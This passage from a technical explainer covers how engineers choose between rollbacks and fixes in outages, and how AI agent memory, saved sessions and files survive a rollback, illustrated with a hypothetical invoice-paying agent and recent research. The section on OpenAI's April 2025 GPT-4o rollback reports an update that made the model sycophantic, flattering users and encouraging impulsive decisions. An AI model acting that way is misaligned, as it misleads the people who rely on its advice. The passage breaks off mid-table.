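- By 11:12 the next morning all primaries were back on the East Coast, but dozens of read-only copies were hours behind, so users saw inconsistent data.
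- The copies caught up by 16:24. GitHub then worked through more than five million webhook events and 80,000 website builds. About 200,000 webhook messages had passed their expiry time, and the system dropped them before engineers extended the limit.
- The site was fully back at 23:03, after 24 hours and 11 minutes.

GitHub reported that it had lost no user data, though staff still had to reconcile the East Coast writes by hand. One of its busiest clusters had 954 of them. If those came in over the full 43 seconds, 30 minutes at the same rate would have produced about 40,000 writes on that cluster alone. The engineers accepted a long outage so that they would have to repair the smaller set of writes instead of the larger one.

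### How often engineers choose each route

Researchers have counted how engineers ended incidents, but not always using the same categories. *How to Fight Production Incidents* (Ghosh et al., 2022) covers 152 serious incidents in Microsoft Teams, and Satarin (2023) lists its results in a talk of the same name. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan et al., 2025) covers serious incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. Two of the researchers on that study sorted each incident by hand according to the main step that ended it. Company policy kept the team from publishing the number of incidents.

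The other two counts draw on several companies. *Failures and Fixes* (Sillito and Kutomi, 2020) analyzed 30 incidents in detail, half from interviews with eight engineers and half from published reports. The bachelor's thesis *Anatomy of a Fix* (Georgiev, 2025) used a language model to sort 1,268 public reports, but only 299 had enough detail to show how the incident ended.

| Incidents | Rolled back | Fixed code or configuration |
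|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Teams | 22.4% | 21.1% |
| Microsoft's generative AI services | 15.2% | 20.6% |
| Interviews and published reports | 5 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Public reports that name a solution | 59 of 299 | 70 of 299 |

Neither fixes nor rollbacks dominate, and most incidents ended in some other way, for example when engineers added capacity or another company repaired its own service. In the generative AI services, 15.2 percent of incidents ended in a rollback, with 8.9 percent involving software deployments and 6.3 percent involving configuration. Fixes ended 20.6 percent, but that includes 5.4 percent in which engineers only raised a limit, such as a timeout. Without those, fixes and rollbacks are equally common.

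Small differences in the table mean little, partly because the categories differ. Georgiev counts switching off a newly enabled feature as a rollback, while Chen and colleagues count disabling a feature as a configuration fix. Georgiev's model also identified only two of the three rollbacks in a sample checked by hand. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) now makes a larger public count possible. It provides 950 incident reports from five cloud services, 832 of which describe how engineers ended the incident.

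Wang, Bansal and colleagues write in *Towards Highly Reliable Services with AIOps* that engineers ended nearly 80 percent of the Teams incidents caused by code or configuration bugs without fixing the code or configuration. According to Satarin, this widely repeated figure is what remains after subtracting code and configuration fixes from all incidents, so it includes outages that had no bug to fix. Among configuration bugs alone, engineers rolled back 47 percent and corrected 21 percent.

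The counts also hide failed rollbacks. If engineers roll back without success and then deploy a fix, a researcher who records only the step that ended the incident will count a fix, which can distort comparisons of speed. In the Teams incidents, fixing code or configuration by hand took significantly longer than rolling back. In the public reports, the median incident lasted 210 minutes with a software fix and 185 with a rollback. But engineers mostly roll back when a recent change is the obvious suspect, and such incidents are probably easier to end, so these figures don't show that a rollback would have shortened the incidents that ended with a fix.

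Sillito and Kutomi studied why engineers choose a fix over a rollback. Ten of their 30 incidents began with a deployment. Engineers ended five of these with a fix, four with a rollback and one by adding capacity. One reason for choosing a fix was that a release often contains many changes, and a rollback removes the good ones too. The other was that a rollback doesn't undo changes to persisted state.

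Their incident 1.8 shows the second problem. A release had a defect in the code that converted cached objects back into a usable form. The test environment had only a local cache, which did not use that code, so the tests passed. In production the service slowed down over several hours as more and more cache lookups failed. The engineer on call rightly suspected the release and began a rollback. But the bad state stayed in the cache and caused errors in the old version, which then looked defective too. The engineer abandoned the rollback, and the team deployed a fix. If the engineer had known that the cache outlived the release, the errors would have been less alarming, and clearing the cache might have allowed the rollback to succeed.

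Engineers in another of the incidents made the opposite mistake. They noticed that a memory leak had started just after a configuration change, but left the change in place because they could not see how it would cause the leak. After several hours of memory analysis, they found that the change was responsible. They later said that a rollback would have ended the incident and pointed them to the cause.

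### Two default rules

Some companies do not leave this choice to the engineer on call. In 2017, the payments company Square required engineers to undo every software change made shortly before an outage, however unlikely it was to be the cause. Bourget, Reyelts and Shay (2017), in *Incident Summary*, call this "non-negotiable". Several of Google's reliability engineers have made similar arguments. Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, writes that after many outages caused by releases, they assume any new release may contain a bug. Mace (2020), in *Generic mitigations*, calls a rollback the most common example of a step that helps in many kinds of outage without requiring a full understanding of the cause. Like Chapman, Mace would end the harm before investigating, and would measure a team by how quickly it does so.

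The opposite rule is to roll forward by default. An article on the programming website DZone quotes a proponent who considers rollbacks riskier and advises, "Always be rolling forward." The article rejects this, noting that even advocates of continuous deployment roll back when a change causes problems. But the rule has a reasonable basis, because teams use their normal deployment process every day and may rarely roll back. A small fix also leaves everyone else's changes in place and avoids the problem that caused Stripe's second outage in 2019, when an old version was no longer compatible with the system around it.

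Rolling forward is hardest to justify when a fix takes a long time to reach users. A reliability engineer who writes as josvisser worked on a large website where engineers always fixed forward. As the site grew, complex builds took more than an hour and deployments took hours or days. Release days began at 9 a.m. with more than a dozen people in a room and often ran into the evening. On one release day, josvisser traced an increase in errors to a few lines of code whose developers were asleep nine time zones away, and rolled the release back. It was the first rollback in the site's ten years. Colleagues objected because their features had to wait a week, but rolling back later became the default.

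Haste is a problem whether engineers roll back or roll forward. According to josvisser, pressure produces poor code that often introduces new faults. Sillito and Kutomi found that engineers tested most of their emergency changes very little. In one incident, an engineer trying to speed up a database copy accidentally deleted about 300 gigabytes, some of it permanently. In another, a rolled-back configuration clashed with other settings because nobody had ever tested them together. Rolling forward has the further disadvantage that someone has to write the fix during the outage, while the old version has at least worked before.

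In Square's outage on 16 March 2017, a failed rollback did little harm. At 9:55 a.m. Square began updating its customer identity service in one data center. Seven minutes later the login service, which depended on the identity service, started to time out. Engineers rolled back all recent changes and had finished with the identity service by 10:23, but the outage continued. Restarting the login service did not help either.

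Square's engineers eventually found that the login service's database was at full capacity. When a transaction failed, the service retried it up to 500 times without pausing, and the retries added to the load that made transactions fail. The engineers wrote, reviewed, built and tested a fix by 11:45. They deployed it in the first data center three minutes later, and payments recovered immediately. The attempted rollback took 13 minutes but did not delay the fix much, because Square's engineers keep looking for other solutions until one has worked. Square deployed software more than 250 times a day at the time, so it could release the fix quickly.

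A rollback is this easy only if the old version can work with the current data. Square's rule would be dangerous after a migration that overwrites old values, and at GitHub it would have put half an hour of users' work at risk. Mace warns that far too many teams believe their rollbacks are safe and learn otherwise during an outage. A team that wants to roll back by default therefore has to keep each release compatible with the one before it and note the exceptions in advance, as Alibaba Cloud recommends.

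### A worked comparison

This example uses invented figures to show how time to restore, harm per minute and the number of records to repair affect the choice. An online shop deploys a release that saves orders in a new format and contains a fault that costs the shop $500 per minute. Each minute, the release saves 200 records in the new format and damages five of them. Repairing or converting one record costs $2.

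After T minutes, the team notices the fault and has to choose. A rollback takes 10 minutes, and a corrected release takes 60. The release continues to write records until the team has replaced it. If the old version cannot read the new format, a rollback means converting every new record, and the costs in dollars from then on are:

- Rollback: 500 × 10 + 2 × 200 × (T + 10) = 9,000 + 400T
- Corrected release: 500 × 60 + 2 × 5 × (T + 60) = 30,600 + 10T

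The team may have two better options. If the old version can read the new format, a rollback leaves only the damaged records to repair. If the developers built a switch for the faulty feature, the team can turn it off in five minutes. The missing feature then costs $50 per minute until the corrected release is ready.

| Route | Cost if noticed after 20 minutes | Cost if noticed after 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
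| Rollback, old version cannot read the new format | $17,000 | $57,000 |
| Corrected release | $30,800 | $31,800 |
| Rollback, old version can read the new format | $5,300 | $6,300 |
| Feature switched off, then corrected release | $5,500 | $6,500 |

If neither of the better options is available, rolling back is preferable for about the first 55 minutes, and releasing a correction is preferable after that. This threshold depends heavily on deployment speed. If the team could deploy a correction in 20 minutes, going forward would be preferable after three minutes. If a correction takes 60 minutes and each attempt has a 30 percent chance of failing, the team needs about 86 minutes on average, and rolling back stays preferable until minute 89.

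The calculation assumes that the team can repair any record for $2, but DoltHub's customer could not recover the deleted values at all. When a fault is destroying data, the team should first stop whatever is deleting or overwriting it, even if that takes the service offline, and then compare the other options. GitHub's engineers made a similar judgment when they accepted a day of poor service rather than risk losing half an hour of users' writes.

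## AI agent memory after a rollback

The shop's damaged orders stayed wrong until someone repaired them, but they did not change how the old software worked. Stored data can change how an AI agent, a language model that acts through tools over many steps, behaves. Agents save notes, facts and past cases to a memory in one session and read them in later ones. When an operator restores an agent's earlier model, prompt (its written instructions) or tools, the memory stays as the faulty version left it, and the restored version acts on what it reads there.

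Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, describe the usual cycle:

1. The agent receives a task, and an embedding model converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. The software compares this list with those of the saved memories and picks the closest few.
3. It adds them to the prompt, and the language model carries out the task with them in view.
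4. The agent may save the task and what it did as a new memory.

Some agents also write general rules or summaries based on several past tasks. Writing to memory doesn't change the language model, so reinstalling an earlier model leaves the memory intact.

### A rule that survives the rollback

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay supplier invoices. Version 1 works well, but on Monday the company deploys version 2, whose new prompt causes it to treat invoice totals as excluding tax. Version 2 pays $1,200 on a $1,000 invoice from Larsen Paper and saves a rule: "Larsen Paper's totals exclude tax. Add 20 percent." On Wednesday evening staff notice several overpayments, and the operator restores version 1 with its old model, prompt and tools.

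On Thursday Larsen Paper sends an invoice for $1,500. Version 1 finds the rule in its memory and pays $1,800. Without the rule it would have paid the right amount. It saves the payment as a completed case. On Friday the agent summarizes the week's cases and writes a new rule: "Office suppliers usually leave tax out of their totals." Now it overpays other suppliers too, and deleting the rule about Larsen Paper would not stop the overpayments.

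Rolling back an AI agent can cause three problems with its memory. The restored version may be unable to find or read what the withdrawn version saved. It may read a note that is wrong. It may also act on later memories based on that note.

### Format: layouts and embeddings

A memory store is a database or a set of files, so the restored version has to be able to read every format the withdrawn version wrote. The language model can read a note in plain text or JSON, but the code that loads the notes may fail on a format it doesn't expect. Saved procedures may also depend on tools that the restored version lacks. If version 2 added a tool for looking up tax rates and saved a procedure that calls it, version 1 can read the procedure but can't carry it out.

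Mixing embeddings from different models can cause failures without an error. Each model represents meaning as a list of numbers in its own way, so lists from two models are not comparable even if they have the same length. Google's current and previous text models both produce 3,072 numbers by default, according to the *Embeddings* section of its developer manual, so a database that checks only the length would accept either. *Gemini Embedding 2*, a product listing by the reseller LLM Gateway, describes the two models as incompatible.

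If version 2 of the invoice agent had also switched to a newer embedding model, version 1 would still find the notes from before Monday after the rollback, but its searches would be unreliable for anything saved since. The mismatch might also keep version 1 from finding the wrong rule until someone re-encoded the newer notes.

Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, measured the loss when queries from a newer model search a million items encoded by an older one. On three text collections, the search found 59 to 72 percent as many of the right items as it did after a full re-encoding. With a much simpler old model, the figure was 21 percent. The text figures are rough because the two models normally produce lists of different lengths (384 and 768 numbers), and the result depends on the method used to match them. Vejendla did not test the rollback case, in which queries from the older model search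 items encoded by the newer one.

The paper's remedy is an adapter, a small function that converts a query encoded by the new model into the old model's encoding. Vejendla trained it on 20,000 items encoded with both models. The best version brought the text searches to 98 or 99 percent of the full result, but reached only 72 percent when the old model was much simpler. It added less than 10 microseconds per query. A team could train an adapter in the opposite direction before an upgrade and keep it for a rollback.

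Re-encoding an agent's own notes with the old model is usually simpler. For 50,000 notes of 100 tokens (short pieces of text) each, the old model has to encode five million tokens, which costs $1 at the $0.20 per million that LLM Gateway lists for Google's newer model. The store needs to have kept the original text and recorded which model encoded each note.

Agents that search millions of documents have more to re-encode when the model changes. *When the Bill Falls* (2026) shows that methods for reusing an old index only postpone this work, because a team must encode every document with the new model before it can retire the index. One such method finds candidates with the old index and re-scores them with the new model, encoding documents only as queries reach them. In the paper's test, this method had encoded 26.4 percent of the documents by the end of the queries and searched almost as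 well as the new model alone. The delay helps with a rollback because the old index remains intact. Retiring that index corresponds to dropping the old column in an expand-and-contract migration.

*RELAY* (2026) describes a method that resembles two-phase deployment. Engineers first adapt the query model to the old document embeddings, then freeze it and train a new document model to match it. The same query model can therefore search both old and new embeddings while documents are being re-encoded. In principle, a team could reverse the re-encoding at any point without breaking search, as long as it kept the adapted query model.

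### Content: how agents copy stored mistakes

Xiong and colleagues used three agents to test how much a wrong memory matters. One wrote code to answer questions about medical records (2,392 tasks), one planned a car's path (2,000 tasks), and one identified attacks on a network (1,200 tasks). Each started with 100 to 180 memories and worked through its tasks in order. The researchers varied only what the agent saved along the way. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed correctly.

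| What the agent saved | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every task | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Tasks that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Tasks whose result matched the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Two of the agents did clearly worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing. The researchers attribute this to a tendency they call experience-following. The more closely a new task resembles a remembered one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the remembered output. The agent therefore repeats bad precedents as well as good ones. If it saves the result of following a bad one, the next similar task has two bad precedents.

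To isolate this effect, the researchers reran the driving tests with the correct path saved in place of the agent's own. The agents that had saved everything, or whatever a language model approved, fell further and further behind this error-free version. In another test, the researchers put errors into the driving agent's starting memory and let it save nothing new. Its performance dropped quickly, within 500 tasks. This test is the closest to a rollback because the model was unchanged and only its memory was bad.

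Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini, which is far weaker than current models. A stronger model might flag a rule that looks odd, but only if it had some reason to. If Larsen Paper's invoices do not show whether the total includes tax, nothing in them contradicts the saved rule.

The study tested deleting memories that the agent had used several times with bad results on average. When results were judged against known answers, this raised accuracy from 39 to 43 percent on medical records and from 63 to 68 percent on network attacks. When a language model judged the results, it lowered accuracy on network attacks from 61 to 53 percent. An operator cleaning up after a rollback therefore needs a reliable way to tell which results were wrong. For invoices, the operator could check against the suppliers' own account statements.

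### Descent: memories made from bad memories

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls the sequence in the invoice example "error reproduction". A wrong rule shapes how the agent does a task, the record of that task goes into memory, and the agent later derives a new rule from the record. Deleting the original rule leaves both the record and the new rule in place.

The risk that an agent saves a bad rule based on work influenced by an earlier bad rule has three factors. Each time the agent writes a rule, q is the chance that it draws on a task in which it had a bad rule in view. In that case, α is the chance that the new rule is also bad, and η is the chance that the software then keeps it. The chance of saving a bad rule this way is qαη. With invented values of q = 0.2, α = 0.5 and η = 0.9, this is 9 percent each time. If the occasions are independent, the chance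 that it happens at least once in 20 is 1 − 0.91²⁰, or about 85 percent. Operators can lower q by excluding records made under a suspect rule, and η by checking new rules before the agent saves them.

The direct evidence that bad rules produce more bad rules is weak. Wang and colleagues labeled a rule bad if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it had retrieved the rule. In most of the six settings, rules with a bad ancestor were bad more often, and the largest gap was 55 points. But some rules may look bad only because they were retrieved for harder tasks, and the paper does not give the number of rules in each group.

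The experiments on whether to store rules are stronger. Agents practiced on household, shopping and science tasks in simulated environments, then took a test with their memory frozen. In one comparison, two versions derived guidance from past records, but one saved it for later tasks and the other discarded it after each task. Discarding it was better in all four settings, by 3 to 12 points in three of them and by 28 points in the fourth, where success rose from 27 to 55 percent. This suggests keeping the records and deriving the rules afresh for each task, which would also leave less to clean up after a rollback. The records would still include tasks done under bad guidance.

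If an agent saves rules, its operator has to find the ones derived from whatever was rolled back. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested how six existing memory systems behave after someone deletes or corrects a source, or a tool changes. The systems left 70 to 94 percent of the affected memories in use, and at least 92 percent of the agent's later actions still relied on invalid information.

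Zhao and colleagues propose withdrawing every affected memory first, then rebuilding what they can from sources that are still valid, and returning a memory to use only after it passes a check. This requires a record of which memories and sources went into each new one. If the invoice agent kept such links in a table, the operator could withdraw rule 412 and everything derived from it with one PostgreSQL command:

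```sql
WITH RECURSIVE suspect(id) AS (
    SELECT 412
  UNION
    SELECT l.child
    FROM MemoryLinks l JOIN suspect s ON l.parent = s.id
)
UPDATE Memories SET active = false
WHERE id IN (SELECT id FROM suspect);
```

If the links are complete, the design ensures that no affected memory stays in use, though this is not an experimental finding. In tests, the method rebuilt between 5 and 45 percent of the memories it classed as repairable, depending on the benchmark and the kind of change. Zhao and colleagues emphasize that this was over 90 percent of what they recovered by attempting every repair, at 24 to 43 percent lower cost. But attempting every repair also recovered less than half of these memories.

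*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes tracing a faulty memory into the agent's claims, plans and tool calls, and repeating only the steps that have no independent support. MemTX, a preventive system mentioned in *When Evidence Changes* (2026), works like a version gate for memory. It holds new memories in a transaction and blocks irreversible tool calls that depend on them until the transaction is complete.

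### OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had a user memory. The update had made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The problem was clear by Sunday, and engineers changed the system prompt that night. On Monday they began a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

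ChatGPT can save facts about its users and read them in later conversations. OpenAI wrote that user memory had in some cases made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI was describing how memory influences the model's answers, and did not single out memories saved while the update was live. The update also included changes meant to make better use of memory, and OpenAI suspected that these, combined with other changes, contributed to the problem.

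OpenAI explained the rollback at length but did not mention reviewing or deleting memories saved while the update was live. If ChatGPT saved, for example, that a user had decided to leave a job after an encouraging conversation, restoring the earlier model would not have removed that note. Whether such notes affected later answers is unknown.

### How rare memory rollback is

Researchers have also paid little attention to undoing memory. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, June 2026) surveyed work on agents whose behavior depends on information kept from earlier interactions. It classified 435 works by the operations they cover. Of these, 269 covered retrieving information, 200 covered writing it, and only 66 covered deleting it. Rollback was the rarest, at 27 works, or 6 percent. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded after memory became corrupted, or what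 it cost.

These are publications, including benchmarks and older studies of human memory, so the survey does not show how many deployed agents can roll back. Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on rollback and related subjects, so they are less likely to have missed it. The count of 27 also combines three abilities: reverting stored information, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and undoing an effect outside the system, such as a payment. They consider the last the rarest. They also found that when systems correct a fact, they rarely re-examine the summaries and skills based on it.

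### ChronoMem

*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, July 2026) supplies part of what the survey found missing. It is a version control system for agent memory, built on Google's open-source Agent Development Kit. Each time the agent saves something, ChronoMem takes a snapshot of the entire memory and writes a short description of what changed. A pointer marks the current snapshot, and the agent can read only that one.

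A user can ask for a rollback in ordinary language, for example "Go back to before you learned that Larsen Paper leaves out tax." ChronoMem then does the following:

1. It searches the descriptions of all versions twice, once by keywords and once by embeddings.
2. It combines the two rankings. A version ranked a in one list and b in the other scores 1/(60 + a) + 1/(60 + b).
3. A second model compares the best candidates with the request and picks one.
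4. ChronoMem loads that snapshot, moves the pointer to it, discards all later versions and updates any external search index.

The formula gives higher scores to versions that rank well in both searches. A version ranked second in each scores 0.0323, while one ranked first and fourth scores 0.0320. Searching descriptions also keeps the amount of search work independent of the memory's size.

To test this, Su and colleagues had an agent take in an entire long conversation, asked it to return to an earlier point, and then questioned it as if the rest had never happened. They used the LoCoMo and MemoryAgentBench benchmarks. The requests to return contained no dates or version numbers. The answer scores cover three small language models.

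| Result | LoCoMo | MemoryAgentBench |
|---|---|---|
| ChronoMem picked exactly the right version | 20.5% | 33.4% |
| The right version was among its top five | 38.9% | 60.2% |
| It picked one within two versions of the right one | 31.2% | 58.0% |
| Answer score after ChronoMem's rollback | 31–39 | 45–55 |
| Answer score with ordinary memory search | 19–29 | 31–36 |
| Answer score with the full conversation and an instruction to ignore the later part | 14–21 | 15–25 |

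(The paper's text gives 39.4 and 65.2 percent for the first two MemoryAgentBench figures, which disagrees with its own table.)

In a test on models with only seven or eight billion parameters, restoring an earlier memory worked better than telling the model to disregard what came later. Adding "ignore anything you learned since Monday" to the prompt may therefore be unreliable, although current models may follow such an instruction better.

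Choosing the version was much less reliable. On LoCoMo, ChronoMem missed the exact version in four out of five cases. A version that is slightly too late may still contain the bad rule, and one that is too early loses good memories, which are hard to recover because ChronoMem discards the later snapshots. An operator should check the proposed version and copy the current memory before rolling back. ChronoMem also accepts an exact version number, which avoids the search.

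Full snapshots also take space. If an agent saves 10,000 one-kilobyte memories and takes a snapshot after each one, the final memory is 10 megabytes, but the snapshots total about 50 gigabytes unless they share unchanged data.

ChronoMem restores only the agent's memory. It does not undo payments, emails or changes in other companies' systems. It updates an external search index after the local restore but does not guarantee that the update succeeds, so a search could still return a withdrawn memory. Su and colleagues have not tested it with many users saving and restoring at once. Google's kit can also rewind a single session, but this does not change information stored for the user as a whole.

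### What a full restore costs

Restoring a whole snapshot removes every memory saved after it was taken, just as restoring a database backup removes every later write. In the invoice example, suppose the agent saves 80 memories a day and someone discovers the wrong rule on Friday evening. The agent has saved 400 memories since Monday morning, starting with the rule. It derived twelve of the others from that rule, five before Wednesday's rollback and seven after.

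| Method | Good memories lost | Bad memories left |
|---|---|---|
| Delete only the rule | 0 | 12 |
| Delete everything version 2 saved | 234 | 7 |
| Restore the snapshot from before the rule | 387 | 0 |
| Withdraw the rule and its descendants | 0 | 0, if the links are complete |

In the example, deleting everything that the faulty version saved loses more than 200 good memories and still misses the seven that version 1 saved while following the bad rule. According to Su and colleagues, Google's cloud service for agent memory can return a single entry to an earlier revision, but doing so also leaves that entry's descendants in place.

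A lost memory can do as much harm as a wrong one. If Larsen Paper changed its bank account on Tuesday and the agent noted this, restoring Sunday's snapshot would erase the note, and the agent would send the next payment to the old account. The operator can reduce this risk by saving the current memory separately before the restore, then checking and adding back notes based on outside evidence, such as a supplier's letter. With 387 good memories, this might take a day.

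Withdrawing only the rule and its descendants is clearly the best method if the agent has recorded which memories it read during each task. The agent has to keep this record from the start, because operators cannot reliably reconstruct it afterward. Without it, restoring a snapshot is the only method in the table that removes every bad memory. Restoring also deletes good memories, and it deletes more of them the more often the agent saves and the later someone notices the fault.

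## Files, records and saved sessions written by AI agents

An agent's file edits, database changes and saved sessions, like its memory, outlast the version that made them. A saved session holds the conversation so far and the agent's position in the task, so that the agent can resume later.

Many agent tools offer what their makers call a rewind, which returns a single session to an earlier point without changing the agent's version. Rolling back the version does not change the agent's sessions, so an operator who withdraws a faulty version may also need to rewind sessions.

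### What checkpoints save and omit

Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Before each user prompt, it saves a checkpoint of the files it has changed with its editing tools. The user can later restore those files, the conversation, or both. Claude Code keeps file copies for a session's latest 100 checkpoints and normally deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one.

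These checkpoints miss changes made outside the main agent's editing tools. If the agent runs a shell command that rewrites a file, a rewind does not restore the old contents unless the agent had also changed that file with an editing tool. Most edits by the user, other sessions or subagents (helper agents that the main one starts) also stay in place. However, if the rewound session has also changed the same file, restoring it can remove everyone's edits.

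When a program runs the agent through a software kit, rewinding the files does not rewind the conversation, according to Anthropic's *File checkpointing*, so the agent's context still describes edits that no longer exist. Before version 2.1.216, a rewind also wrote and deleted through links (paths that lead to a file stored elsewhere). It now skips links and reports how many it skipped.

Google's Agent Development Kit can rewind an agent's session, as described in Google's *Rewind sessions for agents*. LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, saves an agent's progress through a workflow. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeltaBox* that restoring this progress data cannot undo what the agent's commands did to the computer.

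| Tool | What a rewind can restore | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Files changed with its editing tools, and the conversation | Most changes by shell commands and subagents |
| Google's kit | One session's state and saved files | Data shared across a user's sessions or the whole application, and outside systems |
| LangGraph | The saved state of one session | Files and other effects of the agent's commands |

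Google's kit does not restore a session's state and files in one transaction, so Google advises against rewinding a session that is still active. After a rewind, the kit no longer shows the undone requests to the model, but it keeps them in the log so the operator can still find out what the agent did.

### Resuming a session in different code

In LangGraph, an agent is a graph of steps, called nodes, that share a set of saved fields. Each session is a thread, which may pause for days while it waits for a person. According to LangChain's *Backward compatibility*, a paused thread always resumes in the latest deployed code, whereas some workflow systems finish each run in the version that started it. Bug fixes therefore reach running sessions immediately, but every release has to work with all the threads that earlier releases saved.

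Suppose version 1 of the invoice agent pauses at a step named "approve" until a manager responds. Version 2 renames the step "manager_approval". When a manager answers a request from version 1, LangGraph cannot find "approve" and the run fails. If the operator then rolls back, threads paused under version 1 work again, but those paused under version 2 fail.

As with database columns, adding a saved field is usually safe for older code. LangChain's *Managing State Schema Changes Across LangSmith Deployment Versions* explains that renaming a field is unsafe because the thread loses the old value and the new field takes its default. LangChain recommends expand and contract, with the old field kept until no paused thread needs it. It also tells developers to look for paused threads before they remove a step. Before a rollback, an operator has to look for threads paused at steps that the old version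 lacks.

According to Cadance's *Checkpointer and Graph Evolution*, from the manual of another library for building agents as graphs, resuming a thread paused inside a step that has since been removed does nothing and gives no error. The manager's approval would be lost, and the invoice would go unpaid.

After a rollback, a workflow can also reuse saved results for the wrong tasks. One of LangGraph's programming styles replays a workflow from the start when it resumes, reusing saved results instead of repeating finished tasks. It matches results to tasks by their position. Suppose version 1 looks up an exchange rate and then a tax rate, and version 2 looks up a discount first. A thread that paused under version 2 has saved a discount of 0.05, an exchange rate of 1.08 and a tax rate of 0.20. After a rollback, version 1 may take 0.05 as the exchange rate and 1.08 as the tax rate. For an invoice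 of 1,000 euros, it would then pay 1,000 × 0.05 × 2.08 = $104 instead of 1,000 × 1.08 × 1.20 = $1,296.

A changed tool can have a similar effect. Suppose version 2's payment tool accepts a currency, and a thread is waiting for approval to pay 50,000 yen when the software is rolled back. If version 1's tool ignores the unknown currency field and assumes dollars, it pays 50,000 dollars. A tool that rejects unknown fields is much safer because it would stop the payment with an error.

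LangChain suggests letting running sessions finish before a risky change, or giving the new workflow its own name and sending only new sessions to it. With the second approach, the operator can roll back by sending new sessions to the old workflow again. Sessions that started in the new workflow can still finish there, unless its code is dangerous.

Developers can also convert the saved sessions. langmigrate, a tool for LangGraph, does this with paired upgrade and downgrade scripts. In its sample, the upgrade renames one step and moves threads paused at a deleted step to the start of the workflow. The downgrade restores the old name but leaves the moved threads at the start, because the sample does not record where they came from. Down scripts for databases fail in the same way when the upgrade merged two old values into one.

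Release 0.3.26 of Eino, another agent framework, broke the format of saved checkpoints, according to CloudWeGo's *Eino*. Users with older checkpoints need a converter that the developers keep on a separate branch of the code. They did not merge it into the main version because it slows the program and checkpoints are usually short-lived. That is reasonable for a chat that ends within the hour, but less so for an approval that waits two weeks.

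### Restoring files and conversation together

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, tested how much it matters to restore both halves of an agent's state. Their system, published in August 2026, saves a checkpoint whenever the language model is about to make a decision. Each checkpoint pairs the model's context with the files in the working directory. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it goes back:

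1. It reads a summary of the checkpoints and picks one.
2. It writes a note on what it tried and what it learned.
3. The system restores the files and the context to that point.
4. The system adds the note to the context, and the agent continues from there.

In one task, an agent had to repair the astronomy software library Astropy, build a catalog of image files, and leave six deliberately damaged test files unchanged. It repaired the library but then ran the catalog program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid images. An agent that could only continue forward made new damaged files that did not match the originals. An agent that started over after each failure did so 26 times, each time recovering the originals but losing its repairs. AgentRewind returned to the moment before the catalog step, kept the repairs, and met all ten requirements.

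The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time. All the agents used GPT-5.4 on the same 82 engineering tasks.

| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Rewinds files and context, keeps the note | 87.8% |
| Rewinds files only, keeps the note | 65.9% |
| Never rewinds | 62.2% |
| Rewinds both, without the note | 51.2% |
| Rewinds context only, keeps the note | 43.9% |

Rewinding only the agent's context was much worse than not rewinding at all. The agent then works from an earlier point in the conversation while the directory still contains its later changes. An operator can create the same mismatch by restoring an agent's saved sessions but not its files.

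The gain was large partly because Zhuang and colleagues built the tasks from engineering work in which many ordinary steps cannot be undone, although every task has a solution that needs no rewinding. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, AgentRewind raised success only from 78.7 to 83.1 percent. The agent also received feedback on which requirement it had failed, which may not be available in ordinary work. AgentRewind restores only the working directory, so it cannot undo network requests or changes in other services.

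It also does not restore running programs, which may hold file contents in memory. If only the files are restored, a program may continue with data that is no longer on disk. DeltaBox restores both files and memory. It runs agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and stores files in layers. A checkpoint freezes the top layer and puts an empty one above it, so later changes go into the new layer and a rewind only has to switch layers. For memory, DeltaBox keeps a frozen copy of the agent's process, which at first shares its memory with the original. To rewind, it starts a new process from the frozen copy. DeltaBox saves the files and memory between two of the agent's actions, so both are from the same moment.

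DeltaBox saves and restores state quickly because each step changes very little. In the software-repair tasks that Dong and colleagues measured, a step changed about 0.005 percent of the file data and 12.2 percent of the process's memory. DeltaBox took 10.83 milliseconds for a checkpoint and 1.86 for a restore. E2B, an existing sandbox that copies a whole virtual machine, took 1,072 and 425 milliseconds. Runs averaged 26.4 checkpoints and 27.8 restores, which would take about 40 seconds in total with E2B and a third of a second with DeltaBox. That is fast enough for an agent to save its state at every step.

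DeltaBox does not cover files outside the task's own folder, and it cannot undo a write to a remote database. For those, Dong and colleagues point to transactions on the remote service, outputs held back until the work is final, and compensating actions such as a refund.

### Records that others have edited

Both systems assume that only the agent changes the data. In a shared database, going back to an earlier state also removes what people and other agents have written since, as restoring a backup does.

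Suppose the invoice agent also maintains a register of suppliers. The operator deploys version 2 at 09:00, and it wrongly changes payment terms from 30 days to 60. The operator rolls back at 11:00. These are the changes to the register in between:

| Time | Who | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | Version 2 | Larsen Paper: terms from 30 to 60 days |
| 09:20 | Version 2 | Toft Tools: terms from 30 to 60 days |
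| 09:40 | Mia | Larsen Paper: new bank account |
| 10:05 | Version 2 | Novak Print: terms from 30 to 60 days |
| 10:15 | Omar | Novak Print: terms to 45 days, as just agreed with the supplier |
| 10:30 | Payment agent | Toft Tools: next payment from 14 June to 14 July, because of the 60-day terms |

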